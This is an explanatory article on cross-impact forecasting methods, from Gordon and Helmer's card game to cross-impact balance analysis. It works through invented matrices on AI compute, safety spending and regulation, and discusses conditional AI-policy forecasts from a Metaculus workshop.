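# Indirect and feedback effects in cross-impact analysis of AI scaling, safety spending and regulation

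## What a cross-impact matrix records, and what it leaves out

Cross-impact analysis is a family of forecasting methods for questions in which many developments affect one another. For example, tighter regulation of artificial intelligence can directly affect compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, because permits and reporting duties can slow the building of data centres. Regulation may also increase compute indirectly if it makes developers spend more on safety, safer systems win more customers, and the customers' money pays for more compute. A forecaster records such influences pair by pair in a table called the cross-impact matrix, whose cells state how each factor or event affects each other one. By the usual convention, the row influences the column.

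Judging factors two at a time keeps each judgement small, but it splits the indirect path through safety spending across three cells, one for each step. The forecaster has to decide what, if anything, to do with those three steps.

### From a card game to a matrix

Cross-impact analysis began in 1966, when Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer asked whether forecasts could be based on people's perceptions of how future events may interact. They built a game around this question, called Future, for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company, which gave away many thousands of copies as a promotion for its hundredth anniversary. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes how the game worked. Each card showed a future event and its probability, which was largely Gordon and Helmer's own judgement. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to determine whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the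 card over to see its cross impacts, which were changes to the probabilities of other events. For example, the probability of event 12 might go up by 10 percent and that of event 53 down by 15. At the end, the player had a scenario made up of one stack of events that had happened and another of events that had not.

Players could also invest in an event to make it more likely, much as a company invests in research. Indirect effects were part of the idea from the start, since Gordon remarks that the best strategy might be to invest in a secondary or tertiary event whose cross impact favoured the outcome the player wanted.

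Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, programmed the approach at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1968. Their paper of that year, "Initial Experiments with the Cross-Impact Matrix Method of Forecasting", introduced it to other researchers. The program played the game many times and counted how often each event occurred. According to Panula-Ontto's doctoral thesis at Tampere University, *Probabilistic Logics in Foresight*, forecasters were already using the Delphi technique to gather and collate the forecasts of an expert panel, and they wanted a method that also accounted for interactions between the events the panel had judged.

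Others soon simplified the matrix. The University of Sussex's short guide, *Influence Matrix*, says Frederic Vester and Michel Godet modified it during the 1970s, and lists "impact matrix", "networked thinking method" and "sensitivity model" among the tool's other names. Godet's work began with nuclear power. In *Méthode de hiérarchisation des éléments d’un système*, Duperrin and Godet (1973) set out a way to rank the elements of a system and tried it on nuclear energy in its social setting.

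Applications to AI came much later. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from other safety-critical industries for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They "encouraged" cross-impact analysis, the weakest of their three grades of endorsement, and gave Delphi the strongest. By then, Kilian and colleagues had used cross-impact analysis to generate scenarios for AI and society, and Losi had drawn causal maps to find feedback loops in AI regulation.

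### Three things a cell may hold

Panula-Ontto sorts the methods by analytical aim into probabilistic, structural and morphological families. The families differ in what the expert writes in a cell, which matters a good deal for indirect effects.

In the probabilistic family, each cell holds a conditional probability. The rows and columns are events that either happen by some date or do not, and each event starts with an initial probability. The expert then answers the question "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" In Gordon's example from the chemical industry, experts might put the chance of more government intervention in innovation by 2000 at 0.20. If the use of plastics expands sixfold, demand for consumer protection and pollution control should grow too, so they might enter 0.30 in the cell. The first computer programs used impact coefficients between −10 and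 +10 for the same purpose.

In the structural family, rows and columns are factors that can rise or fall, and each cell holds a score for how strongly one factor influences another. CEE India's *Matrix of Influence*, a guide for learners, uses the same question for every pair: "Is there a direct influence of factor A on factor B?" A "no" scores 0, and a "yes" scores 1, 2 or 3 for a weak, medium or intense influence. Some versions record only whether an influence exists, as 0 or 1. Others add a sign, so that a negative score means an increase in the row factor reduces the column factor.

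The morphological family works with judgements of compatibility. Its best-developed member is cross-impact balance analysis, or CIB, in which each factor takes one of a few named states, such as "strict" or "light" for regulation. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) explains that experts judge whether each state of one factor promotes or restricts each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. Five factors with two states each form 20 ordered pairs, and each pair needs four judgements, making 80 in total. Software then searches for combinations of states that the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* calls "mutually supportive". Older morphological methods record only whether two states can go together, yes or no.

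Compatibility judgements can reveal an indirect link without anyone computing its strength. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances each agree with a statement, reject it or are indifferent to it. Ray influences Helen and Helen influences Tom, but Tom and Ray have no direct influence on each other. Only two of the 243 possible combinations are consistent with every influence in the matrix, and in both of them Tom and Ray hold the same opinion.

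Cross-impact methods differ in whether they ask only about direct influence. The influence score and Weimer-Jehle's judgements are both limited to direct effects. Gordon asks for the new probability of event n once event m has occurred, without that limit, so an expert may consider everything that would follow from m, by whatever route. Two experts with identical beliefs about the world, answering these different questions, could therefore fill the same cell with "no direct influence" in one case and a large change in probability in the other.

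### Five factors and eight scores

A small matrix makes the problem concrete. It has five factors:

- compute, C;
- data, D, the material on which developers train models;
- deployed capability, K, what the AI systems in actual use can do;
- safety spending, S, the money, staff and compute that developers or governments devote to making AI systems safe;
- regulation, R, the strictness of the rules that bind developers.

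The cells hold signed influence scores from −3 to +3. These scores are invented to keep the arithmetic short; no expert supplied them.

| Row influences column | C | D | K | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** (compute) | – | 0 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| **D** (data) | 0 | – | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| **K** (deployed capability) | +2 | 0 | – | 0 | +2 |
| **S** (safety spending) | 0 | 0 | +1 | – | 0 |
| **R** (regulation) | −1 | −1 | 0 | +2 | – |

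Each of the eight non-zero scores has a plausible reason, but the evidence is much stronger for some of the signs than for others.

| Link | Score | A plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| C on K | +3 | More compute trains larger models and serves more users |
| D on K | +2 | More and better data improve the trained model |
| K on C | +2 | Capable products bring in revenue and investment that pay for chips |
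| K on R | +2 | Powerful systems alarm voters and legislators |
| S on K | +1 | Developers can release safer systems sooner and more widely |
| R on C | −1 | Permits and compliance costs slow new data centres |
| R on D | −1 | Privacy and copyright rules shrink the usable data |
| R on S | +2 | Mandatory tests and audits oblige developers to spend |

A first reading of the matrix only requires adding up its rows and columns. In the usual practice, as Panula-Ontto describes it, the sum of a row, ignoring signs, indicates how much a factor influences the others, and the sum of a column indicates how much it depends on them. Here the rows for capability (K) and regulation (R) each sum to 4, the highest row total, and the column for K sums to 6, twice the next highest. Regulation therefore ties with capability as the most influential factor, and capability is by far the most dependent. But the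 cell for R's effect on K is zero, so any effect of regulation on capability has to be traced through the other factors.

### Reading the chains by hand

A *direct effect* is the effect of one factor on another that passes through no other factor in the matrix. The effect of compute on capability (C on K) is direct, with a score of +3. An *indirect effect* passes through one or more other factors in the matrix. Safety spending has no direct effect on compute (the cell for S on C is zero), but it affects compute indirectly because S raises K and K raises C. Multiplying the scores along this path gives 1 × 2 = +2, although this treats labels such as "medium" as measured quantities, which is open to question. A longer path from S to K to R to C gives 1 × 2 × −1 = −2, because the added capability also leads to more regulation, which reduces compute.

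Regulation has no direct effect on capability but three two-step paths to it:

- through compute, −1 × 3 = −3;
- through data, −1 × 2 = −2;
- through safety spending, 2 × 1 = +2.

Together, regulation's paths to capability come to −3. Without the numbers, a forecaster could not have determined even the sign. Panula-Ontto gives the rule analysts use for maps that show only plus and minus signs. A path is negative if it contains an odd number of negative links and positive otherwise, and the total has a definite sign only if all the paths have the same sign. Regulation's paths have different signs, so the rule gives an indeterminate result. Panula-Ontto notes that such results often dominate in practice.

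The *total effect* combines the direct effect with all indirect effects. For R on K, the cell contributes 0 and the two-step paths contribute −3, but the total also includes chains that return to a factor they have already visited, called *feedback loops*. Compute and capability form a *reinforcing* loop because each raises the other. The product of their effects is positive (3 × 2 = +6), so an initial rise in compute leads to a further rise. In a *balancing* loop, the returning effect weakens the first change, as when capability brings on regulation, regulation holds back compute, and less compute means less capability (2 × −1 × 3 = −6).

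The matrix contains four loops, and all of them pass through capability.

| Loop | Product | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| K → C → K | +6 | Reinforcing |
| K → R → C → K | −6 | Balancing |
| K → R → D → K | −4 | Balancing |
| K → R → S → K | +4 | Reinforcing |

The three loops through regulation sum to −6, so on the raw scores they exactly cancel the +6 loop between compute and capability. But they are one step longer, so shrinking the scores weakens them more. Halving every score in the matrix reduces the compute loop to +1.5 and the regulation loops to a total of −0.75, which offsets only half of it. Methods that add up ever longer chains have to shrink the scores in a similar way to keep the sum finite, so in those methods regulation only partly offsets the reinforcing compute loop.

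The forecaster originally asked what tighter regulation does to compute, and the matrix cell gives a direct effect of −1. There is no two-step path from R to C, but there are three three-step chains. The chain through data and capability scores −4, and the chain through safety spending and capability scores +4. In the third, which scores −6, regulation lowers compute, which lowers capability, which lowers compute again. On the raw scores, the three-step effects therefore total −6, six times the direct effect. Hardly anyone would believe that of a real economy, and it shows how much the result depends on how the chains are treated.

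### What pairs of factors cannot show

Whether an influence is "direct" depends on the list of factors. Panula-Ontto points out that a direct influence is one with no mediating element *in the model*, so adding a mediator changes the pattern of direct links. For example, capability presumably influences legislators through accidents, news coverage and lobbying. If the forecaster added "accidents" as a sixth factor, part of the +2 for K on R would have to move into the new row and column. The zero for R on K is also debatable. A rule that forbids the release of a model affects deployed capability without acting through compute, data or safety spending, so a forecaster who expects such rules would want a negative score there. But if the expert enters −2 because regulation will slow compute, and a calculation then adds the path through compute, the same effect is counted twice.

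Gordon warns that a cross-impact study omits any influence from outside the chosen set of factors. The five-factor matrix, for example, has no row for chip supply or for competition between countries. Adding factors requires many more judgements, because n factors make n² − n cells. Five factors need 20 judgements, ten need 90 and forty need 1,560. Gordon reports that most studies use between 10 and 40 events, and that people are likely to lose attention before finishing the larger ones.

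A chain also differs from a joint effect. Compute and data each have their own score on capability, and a forecaster who adds the two scores assumes that either would help without the other. If extra compute is worth little without extra data, no single cell can record that. Gordon concedes that the important interactions may involve triplets and larger groups, and that collecting judgements on them would be far more complex. By Panula-Ontto's count, a full description of five yes-or-no events, with a probability for each event under every combination of the other four, takes 160 values, while a matrix of Gordon and Hayward's kind takes 25 (five initial probabilities and 20 conditional ones). Using the smaller set requires an assumption about how separate influences combine.

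The cells also don't record dates or delays. Panula-Ontto observes that the early probabilistic methods place all events in one undivided "future", so a simulated run may determine a policy's outcomes before it determines whether the policy came about. In the five-factor matrix, the +2 for K on R would be the same whether legislators respond within months or take ten years. But the balancing loops might take effect too late to matter if the loop between compute and capability runs several times first.

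Forecasters have responded to the chains and loops in four ways. Some argue that experts who give conditional probabilities have already taken the indirect effects into account, so the forecaster should test the probabilities for coherence and not add the chains again. Others look for combinations of states that support one another, and the chains affect which combinations survive. A third group treats the scores as direct effects only and calculates the indirect effects by multiplying the scores along every chain and adding the products. A fourth group replaces the matrix with a simulation over time, in which the modeller has to state how fast each factor responds to the others.

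## First view: experts' conditional probabilities already contain the indirect effects

Suppose an expert judges that strict AI regulation would lower the chance of reaching a capability milestone by 2030 from 50 to 40 percent. If the expert has thought the matter through, the 40 percent already allows for the data centres that regulation delays, the safety work it forces on developers, and whatever legislators do in response. An analyst who then multiplied the link from regulation to compute by the link from compute to capability, and added the result, would count that indirect effect twice.

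Probability theory supports this reading. Write R for strict regulation, S for a rise in safety spending and K for the milestone. Then

P(K | R) = P(K | R and S) × P(S | R) + P(K | R and not S) × P(not S | R).

The two sides are equal, even though only the right-hand side explicitly includes the route through safety spending. The same holds for any number of intermediate events, including ones nobody listed. For instance, an expert who knows the industry can allow for chip supply, which the five-factor matrix leaves out. Feedback loops pose no special difficulty either, because the question is whether something happens by a given date, and the answer should already reflect any loop that has time to run before then.

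Only some cross-impact studies ask for probabilities of this kind. In others, as Gordon explains, experts judge each event as if none of the others had occurred, and the calculation adds the events' influences on each other afterwards. In the version Gordon calls "more elegant and frequently used", experts keep the whole set of events in mind, and the calculation mainly tests whether their initial and conditional probabilities are consistent.

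### Gordon and Hayward's procedure

The simplest test looks at one pair of events. Suppose event n has a probability of 0.50 and event m has 0.60. Out of 100 possible futures, n occurs in 50 and m in 60, so they must occur together in at least 10. An expert therefore cannot claim that n never happens when m does. In general the probability of n given m has to lie between

(P(n) − 1 + P(m)) / P(m) and P(n) / P(m),

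which here means between 0.17 and 0.83. If an answer falls outside the limits, Gordon sends the experts back to decide which of their judgements was wrong, and he counts what they learn in doing so among the main benefits of the method.

A computer then plays the matrix as a game of chance. In place of the impact coefficients of the 1968 program, Gordon's later account uses odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. When event m occurs, the program applies the rule

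new odds of n = current odds of n × (odds of n given m / initial odds of n).

In Gordon's example, one event has a probability of 0.25, or odds of 0.33, and a second event would raise it to 0.60, or odds of 1.50. The occurrence of the second event therefore multiplies the odds of the first by 4.5. A similar ratio, which the analyst derives from the same numbers, applies when the second event fails to occur. The program proceeds as follows:

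1. Draw an undecided event at random.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and let the event occur if the number is below its current probability.
3. Adjust the odds of the other events.
4. Repeat until every event is decided, which completes one play.
5. Play many times and count how often each event occurs.

This procedure passes effects along chains whether or not the experts intended it. For example, three events could each have an invented initial probability of 0.50: a strict AI law passes, developers double their safety spending, and most large hospitals adopt AI diagnosis. The law would raise the probability of doubled spending to 0.80, and doubled spending would raise the probability of adoption to 0.80. Every other cell stays at 0.50, so the law has no direct effect on adoption. If the program draws the law first, the law passes, and the program draws spending next, spending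 doubles with probability 0.80. Adoption then has a probability of 0.80 if spending doubled and 0.20 if it did not. Hospitals therefore adopt AI in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of such plays, although the cell for the law's effect on adoption holds 0.50.

The whole chain takes effect only when the program draws the events in that order, which happens in one play out of six. Across all six orders, adoption accompanies the law in just 53 percent of plays. The final probabilities do capture "the influence of longer impact chains", as Panula-Ontto writes, but the random order weakens that influence considerably.

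Suppose the expert had worked through the chain beforehand, entered 0.68 for adoption given the law, and filled in the reverse cells to match. Adoption would then occur in 75 percent of the plays in which the law passes, because the program counts the indirect effect through safety spending twice. Gordon expects the final probabilities to stay close to the initial ones when experts have considered all the events together. In this example all three probabilities stay at exactly 0.50, so comparing them would not reveal the double counting. Anyone who holds the first view should use the run to look for contradictions, not to replace the experts' conditional probabilities.

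### Turoff's formula

Murray Turoff's version of 1972 needs no dice. It gives the probability of event i as a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0 and 1:

P(i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−G(i) − Σ C(i,k) × P(k))).

The sum runs over the other events k in the set. C(i,k) is the strength of k's influence on i, and G(i) stands for the combined influence of everything outside the set. Nobody has to estimate these quantities directly, because the analyst can work them out from ordinary conditional probabilities. Writing L(p) for the natural logarithm of the odds of p,

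C(i,k) = (L(P(i | k)) − L(P(i))) / (1 − P(k)),

and G(i) is whatever remains of L(P(i)) after subtracting the sum. In the hospital example, the law moves the log-odds of doubled spending from 0 to 1.39 while its own probability moves from 0.50 to 1, which makes C equal to 2.77. If the law is the only other event in the set, G is −1.39, and ruling the law out would bring the chance of doubled spending down to 0.20.

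The outside term shows the limits of the event set. If the analyst added an industry-wide insurance requirement as a fourth event, part of G would move into a new C.

The formula fits the first view well. Setting the law's probability to 1 and leaving the other events at their initial values returns exactly the conditional probabilities the expert gave. Chains of effects enter the calculation again only if the analyst feeds the changed probabilities back into the formula or builds a scenario step by step. Turoff did build scenarios, and Gordon reports that he treated every event with a probability of 0.5 or higher as occurring and every other event as not occurring. But the formula will reproduce any set of answers, including contradictory ones. Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, lists the approach under the heading "assumed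 consistency".

### When the experts' pairs contradict one another

Consistency is a strong assumption. The probability that events a and b both happen equals P(a | b) × P(b) and also P(b | a) × P(a), so the two products must agree. They don't agree in the matrix that Gordon uses to illustrate his method. Event 1 has a probability of 0.25 and event 2 has a probability of 0.40. The matrix gives event 1 a probability of 0.60 if event 2 occurs, so the probability of both is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. But it gives event 2 a probability of 0.50 if event 1 occurs, so the probability of both is 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125. Every cell in the matrix lies within Gordon's limits, so his test doesn't detect the contradiction.

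A set of estimates can also be impossible even when every pair is consistent in both directions. An expert might give each of three rival developers a 0.5 chance of having the most capable model in 2030. Only one of them can lead, so the probability that one leads given that another does is 0. Any two of these estimates are consistent, but all three add up to 1.5, which is more than the maximum of 1.

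To catch such cases, the analyst has to look for a *joint distribution*, which assigns a probability to every complete combination of events. If each of n events either happens or doesn't, there are 2ⁿ combinations, and their probabilities must add up to 1. Norman Dalkey did this in the early 1970s. According to Roponen and Salo's *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, his method computes a feasible set of scenario probabilities from a matrix that already obeys the laws of probability.

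Duperrin and Godet's SMIC method (French for "cross-impact systems and matrices") also deals with matrices that break those laws. Experts estimate each event's initial probability, its probability if each other event occurs, and its probability if each other event fails to occur. According to Panula-Ontto, these numbers must all lie between 0 and 1, each pair of events must have the same joint probability whichever event is conditioned on, and the two conditional probabilities must average out to the initial one. An optimisation program then looks for the numbers closest to the experts' estimates that meet these conditions. The method uses the results to rank all 2ⁿ scenarios by probability.

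The work required grows quickly with the number of events. Six events, the most that Godet recommends, already require 66 probabilities from each expert and produce 64 scenarios. Also, if the program changes an expert's 0.68 to 0.61 to make the whole set of probabilities consistent, the new number is no longer anyone's judgement of the routes from the law to hospital adoption.

Other researchers doubted the Monte Carlo method itself. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, set out requirements for admissible sets of probabilities and gave bounds on the chance that several events occur together. They thought these bounds could replace the Monte Carlo runs. Battelle's BASICS method instead dropped conditional probabilities. Its experts choose from a fixed set of adjustments, so that a "+2" raises a probability of 0.6 to 0.838 whatever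 the initial estimate was. The experts no longer have to follow the consistency rules, but the cell no longer holds the total judgement on which the first view depends.

### Multipliers, bounds and networks

Recent work at Aalto University in Finland keeps the probabilities and makes them easier to give. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, ask how many times more likely an outcome a becomes once it is known that b occurs. The answer is a multiplier,

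C(a,b) = P(a | b) / P(a) = P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)).

A multiplier of 1 means that a and b are independent. In the hospital example, adoption given the law has a multiplier of 0.68 / 0.50 = 1.36. The multiplier is the same in both directions, so experts fill in only half the matrix and the contradiction in Gordon's example cannot arise. No multiplier can exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two probabilities, so an event with a 50 percent chance can at most become twice as likely.

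Experts can give an interval instead of a single number, and each interval rules out some joint distributions. Before the next question, software computes the range of answers consistent with their earlier ones. At the end, it computes the highest and lowest risk the remaining distributions allow.

Salo and colleagues illustrate this with a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium, using nine uncertain factors that form 1,152 scenarios. The risk is the probability that radiation exceeds a safety threshold. When they specified only the probabilities of the individual outcomes, the upper bound on this risk was 0.576. Adding multipliers for the factors known to be linked lowered it only to 0.571. Adding that six of the factors were almost independent of one another lowered it to 0.427. They warn that these numbers do not indicate how safe the site is. Still, ruling out links among factors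 lowered the bound much more here than describing the links that exist. This matters for cross-impact work in general because a half-filled matrix leaves the missing pairs free to take almost any value.

Roponen and Salo accept experts' contradictory answers and fit the closest joint distribution to them. In their example of a fictional island's electricity supply, plausible multipliers for nuclear and renewable power produce joint probabilities that sum to 1.014. The fitting procedure adds one factor at a time, keeps the estimated probability of each outcome, and minimises the squared differences from the joint probabilities implied by the experts' answers. They also applied it to the future of 3D printing in the Finnish Defence Forces, where 11 factors with three outcomes each form 177,147 scenarios. The computation took 3.9 seconds on a laptop, whereas a Monte Carlo run would need a very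 large number of plays to estimate the rarer scenarios at all.

The speed comes from letting experts declare two factors irrelevant to each other once the outcome of a third is known. These statements also turn the result into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of arrows between factors in which each factor has a table of probabilities for every combination of outcomes of the factors that point to it. In the hospital example, if the law affects adoption only through safety spending, the network has one arrow from the law to spending and another from spending to adoption. The 0.68 then follows from the network's tables, with the indirect effect counted once.

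The first view needs qualifying, because probability theory allows a modeller to calculate indirect effects, provided that someone has stated which direct links are absent. But the arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, as Panula-Ontto points out, so none of the four loops in the five-factor matrix could appear in one. A modeller can get round this by splitting each factor into dated copies, such as compute in 2027 and compute in 2028, but this requires many more probabilities.

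### Conditional forecasts on AI policy

AI policy forecasters already produce numbers of this kind, usually without calling them cross-impacts. In 2023 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. About 20 forecasters and specialists took part, and an average of five or six answered each question. Most questions asked either how likely a policy was if some development came first, or how likely a development was with and without a policy. The answers to either kind of question could go in a cell of Gordon's matrix.

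| If this happens | Chance of this | With | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moderate AI catastrophe before 2025 | US limits on training compute by 2025 | 30% | 10% |
| Limits on training compute | More than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 | 68% | 51% |
| Restrictions on AI models calling themselves through their developers' interfaces | AI agents repeatedly improve their own software "wrappers" | 67% | 90% |

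Metaculus doesn't label the 51 and 68 percent figures, but it reports them with the finding that compute limits would slightly increase the number of frontier developers, so the higher figure must belong to the case with limits. Participants thought limits would stop the leading companies from racing ahead on compute, which would leave more competitors within reach. Their conditional probability already includes this indirect effect, without an analyst having to multiply probabilities along a causal chain.

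Participants also gave a median of four developers at the forefront when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution, and an upper quartile of seven. These figures are hard to reconcile with an even chance of more than ten in 2030, unless participants expected the field to be much narrower when transformative AI arrived. The forecasts date from the first months of self-prompting agents such as Auto-GPT, and Metaculus itself rated their resilience as low to moderate. They are better evidence of how people use conditional questions than of the effects of AI policy.

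### A conditional probability is not a causal effect

Roponen and Salo's multipliers measure dependence of any kind, causal or not. They give the example of a building with one alarm for heat and another for smoke. When one rings, the other probably will too, though neither sets the other off. Similarly, a serious AI accident might push legislators to pass a law and, separately, frighten developers into spending more on safety. The law and the higher spending would then tend to occur together even if the law had no effect on spending.

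Metaculus concluded that raising the chance of interface restrictions could be a high-impact intervention, because the estimated chance of self-improvement was 90 percent without them and 67 percent with them. But workshop participants put the chance of restrictions by 2027 at 7 percent, and the chance of restrictions together with export controls on language models at 5 percent, so most futures with restrictions also have export controls. With both policies, the chance of self-improvement was 60 percent. These figures imply a chance of about 85 percent with restrictions alone, close to the 90 percent without them. That estimate is rough because the inputs are rounded medians from small groups, but most of the apparent effect of the restrictions seems to come from futures that also have export controls.

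Salo and colleagues do not regard the lack of causal direction as a defect, because someone assessing a waste repository needs to know how likely a dangerous combination is and does not need to know which factor caused which. Their reasoning is sound for forecasting and estimating risk, but it does not help a government that wants to know what would happen if it passed a law. Gordon recommends his matrix for this kind of policy test.

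A forecaster can instead ask the causal question of what would happen if the government imposed the rule and everything before it stayed the same. The answer still includes the rule's direct and indirect effects, so the main point of the first view holds. But causal answers need not obey the symmetry that SMIC and the multipliers enforce. A law may increase safety spending even if safety spending does nothing to bring about a law. The 0.24 and 0.125 in Gordon's matrix may have a similar explanation, if his experts imagined a different event coming first each time. An analyst who adjusts causal answers to pass a test for conditional probabilities would remove real information.

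### When three events combine

Even a consistent set of pairwise probabilities does not determine the probabilities of three events together. Suppose that compute growing tenfold, usable data doubling, and AI systems reaching some milestone each have a probability of 0.50, and that every pair is independent. All the multipliers are 1, so the matrix appears to show three unrelated events. Yet the probability of the milestone when both compute and data have grown could be anything from 0 to 1 with the same pairwise probabilities.

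Roponen and Salo accept this limitation. The number of multipliers grows with the square of the number of factors, while the number of scenarios grows exponentially, so many joint distributions usually fit the same answers equally well. Their program starts from equal probabilities and tends to stay near them where the experts gave no information. To see how much the pairwise answers leave undetermined, the analyst can also ask for the distribution that makes a particular scenario as likely as possible. The same gap is less visible in Gordon's odds rule, which assumes that separate effects multiply. If compute and data each multiplied the odds of the milestone by 4, the program would multiply them by 16 when both grew, whether or not anyone believed that.

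Asking for every combination is rarely practical. By Panula-Ontto's count, a factor with four outcomes that depends on five other four-outcome factors needs 4,096 conditional probabilities. Forecasters can still ask about the few combinations of factors they have reason to think interact, as the workshop did with interface restrictions and export controls. Without that question, nobody could have seen how little the restrictions might achieve alone.

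## Second view: look for combinations of states that support one another

An expert may hesitate to put a probability on strict AI regulation but still be confident that strict rules make developers spend more on safety. Cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) uses judgements of the second kind. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed it in 2001 and published a full account in 2006. More than 100 studies have used it, according to *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain* (Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues, 2023).

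Weimer-Jehle presents CIB as an answer to critics of the older cross-impact methods, who objected that expert judgements are too weak a basis for complex calculations. On this view, a score of +2 is too rough to multiply along a chain, because nobody knows what a medium effect of a medium effect amounts to. But forecasters can use rough scores to tell which of two opposing influences is stronger. They therefore look for combinations of states that support one another, rather than estimating the size of indirect effects.

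The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) argues that scenario workshops and causal-loop diagrams cannot effectively combine influences of different strengths across many connected systems. The model instead uses CIB to combine judgements about 11 global systems (summarised in Homer-Dixon, *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5*, 2025).

### The consistency test

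CIB's term for a factor is *descriptor*, and a scenario picks one state for every descriptor. Write z(i) for the state that descriptor i takes in the scenario, and C(i→j; k, l) for the score of state k of descriptor i on state l of descriptor j. The *impact sum* of state l is then

θ(j, l) = Σ C(i→j; z(i), l),

where the sum runs over all the other descriptors i. It measures how much support the rest of the scenario gives to that state. A *consistent scenario* is one in which every descriptor is in its best-supported state:

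θ(j, z(j)) ≥ θ(j, l) for every descriptor j and every state l of j.

A chosen state passes the test even if its impact sum only ties with that of the highest-scoring alternative. The difference between the two sums measures how strongly the other descriptors support the chosen state, and the smallest such difference across all descriptors is the scenario's consistency value.

A small example has three descriptors, each with two states: compute growth (Fast or Slow), regulation (Strict or Light) and safety spending (High or Low). The scores are invented, as they were in the five-factor matrix. This example leaves out capability, so the influence of compute on regulation, which passed through capability in the five-factor matrix, now counts as direct.

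| Row influences column | Fast | Slow | Strict | Light | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast** compute | – | – | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Slow** compute | – | – | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Strict** regulation | −1 | +1 | – | – | +2 | −2 |
| **Light** regulation | +1 | −1 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| **High** safety spending | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| **Low** safety spending | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

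To test Fast-Strict-High, the analyst adds up its three rows. Fast compute gets −1 from strict regulation and +2 from high safety spending, for a total of +1. Slow compute gets −1. Strict regulation gets +2 from fast compute, and high safety spending gets +2 from strict regulation. Each state scores higher than its alternative, so the scenario is consistent.

The table below gives the impact sums for all eight combinations. Each rival state has the same sum with the opposite sign, so a negative number means the combination supports Slow, Light or Low instead.

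| Scenario | Fast | Strict | High | Descriptors in the wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Strict-High | +1 | +2 | +2 | none |
| Fast-Strict-Low | −3 | +2 | +2 | compute, safety spending |
| Fast-Light-High | +3 | +2 | −1 | regulation, safety spending |
| Fast-Light-Low | −1 | +2 | −1 | compute, regulation |
| Slow-Strict-High | +1 | −1 | +2 | compute, regulation |
| Slow-Strict-Low | −3 | −1 | +2 | regulation, safety spending |
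| Slow-Light-High | +3 | −1 | −1 | compute, safety spending |
| Slow-Light-Low | −1 | −1 | −1 | none |

Only Fast-Strict-High and Slow-Light-Low are consistent. Strict rules therefore go together with fast compute, even though their direct effect on it is negative.

### How the indirect effect enters

This happens because strict rules raise safety spending, and high safety spending adds +2 to fast compute, which outweighs the −1 that comes directly from the rules. CIB uses the score from regulation to safety spending only to determine which state safety spending takes, so raising that score from +2 to +3 would make no difference to compute. It does not multiply the scores along the path to get 2 × 2 = +4.

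The direct effect matters more. If strict regulation scored −2 on fast compute, the two influences would cancel and Fast-Strict-High would pass only because ties pass. At −3, that scenario would fail, leaving Slow-Light-Low as the only consistent one.

Feedback loops enter the analysis in the same way. Fast compute promotes strict rules, strict rules promote high safety spending, and high safety spending promotes fast compute. This reinforcing loop can hold all three descriptors in either set of states, which is why the example has two consistent scenarios with no states in common.

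The method needs no scaling factor, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the consistent scenarios unchanged. Weimer-Jehle proves that the analyst may even use a different positive multiplier for each descriptor that receives influence. But CIB still adds scores, and Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026), in *Beyond Consistent Scenarios*, point out that addition treats the distances between ranks as meaningful, although the scores only rank influences. This doesn't affect the result in the three-descriptor example, since the only addition sets one weak influence against one medium influence, and the medium one is stronger whatever numbers stand for the two labels. With two weak influences against one medium influence, the result would depend on whether "medium" means exactly twice as much as "weak".

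Weimer-Jehle shows that adding scores can still capture joint effects, like the one between compute and data. Suppose a leap in capability gets +1 from each input that is plentiful and −2 from each that is scarce, with the opposite scores for no leap. If compute and data are both plentiful, the leap has an impact sum of +2. If only one is, the sum is −1, and no leap is better supported. He proves that CIB can represent any system with a finite number of states, although complicated joint effects may require extra descriptors that represent nothing in the world and are included only to make the sums work.

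Consistency here means agreement with the experts' scores. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, classes the method as "qualitative-semiquantitative" and gives as one limitation that it studies mental models of reality rather than reality itself. If the panel is wrong about the link from safety spending to compute, Fast-Strict-High reproduces that error even though it is consistent.

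### Succession and its artefacts

Software can find the consistent scenarios by testing every combination. It can also use *succession*, in which it starts from any combination, moves descriptors to their best-supported states, and repeats until nothing changes or the combinations recur in a cycle. Weimer-Jehle describes four rules for doing this:

- *global*: change every descriptor that is in the wrong state at once, which is the usual rule;
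- *incremental*: do the same, but move each descriptor only to a neighbouring state, such as from low to medium;
- *local*: change only the descriptor with the largest gap between its present state and its best-supported one;
- *adiabatic*: rank the descriptors from fastest to slowest, and change only the first one that is in the wrong state.

All four rules have the same consistent scenarios as end points, but they can produce different cycles. In the three-descriptor example, the global rule never reaches a consistent scenario from any of the other six combinations. They form two cycles of three steps each:

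- Fast-Light-Low → Slow-Strict-Low → Slow-Light-High → Fast-Light-Low;
- Fast-Strict-Low → Slow-Strict-High → Fast-Light-High → Fast-Strict-Low.

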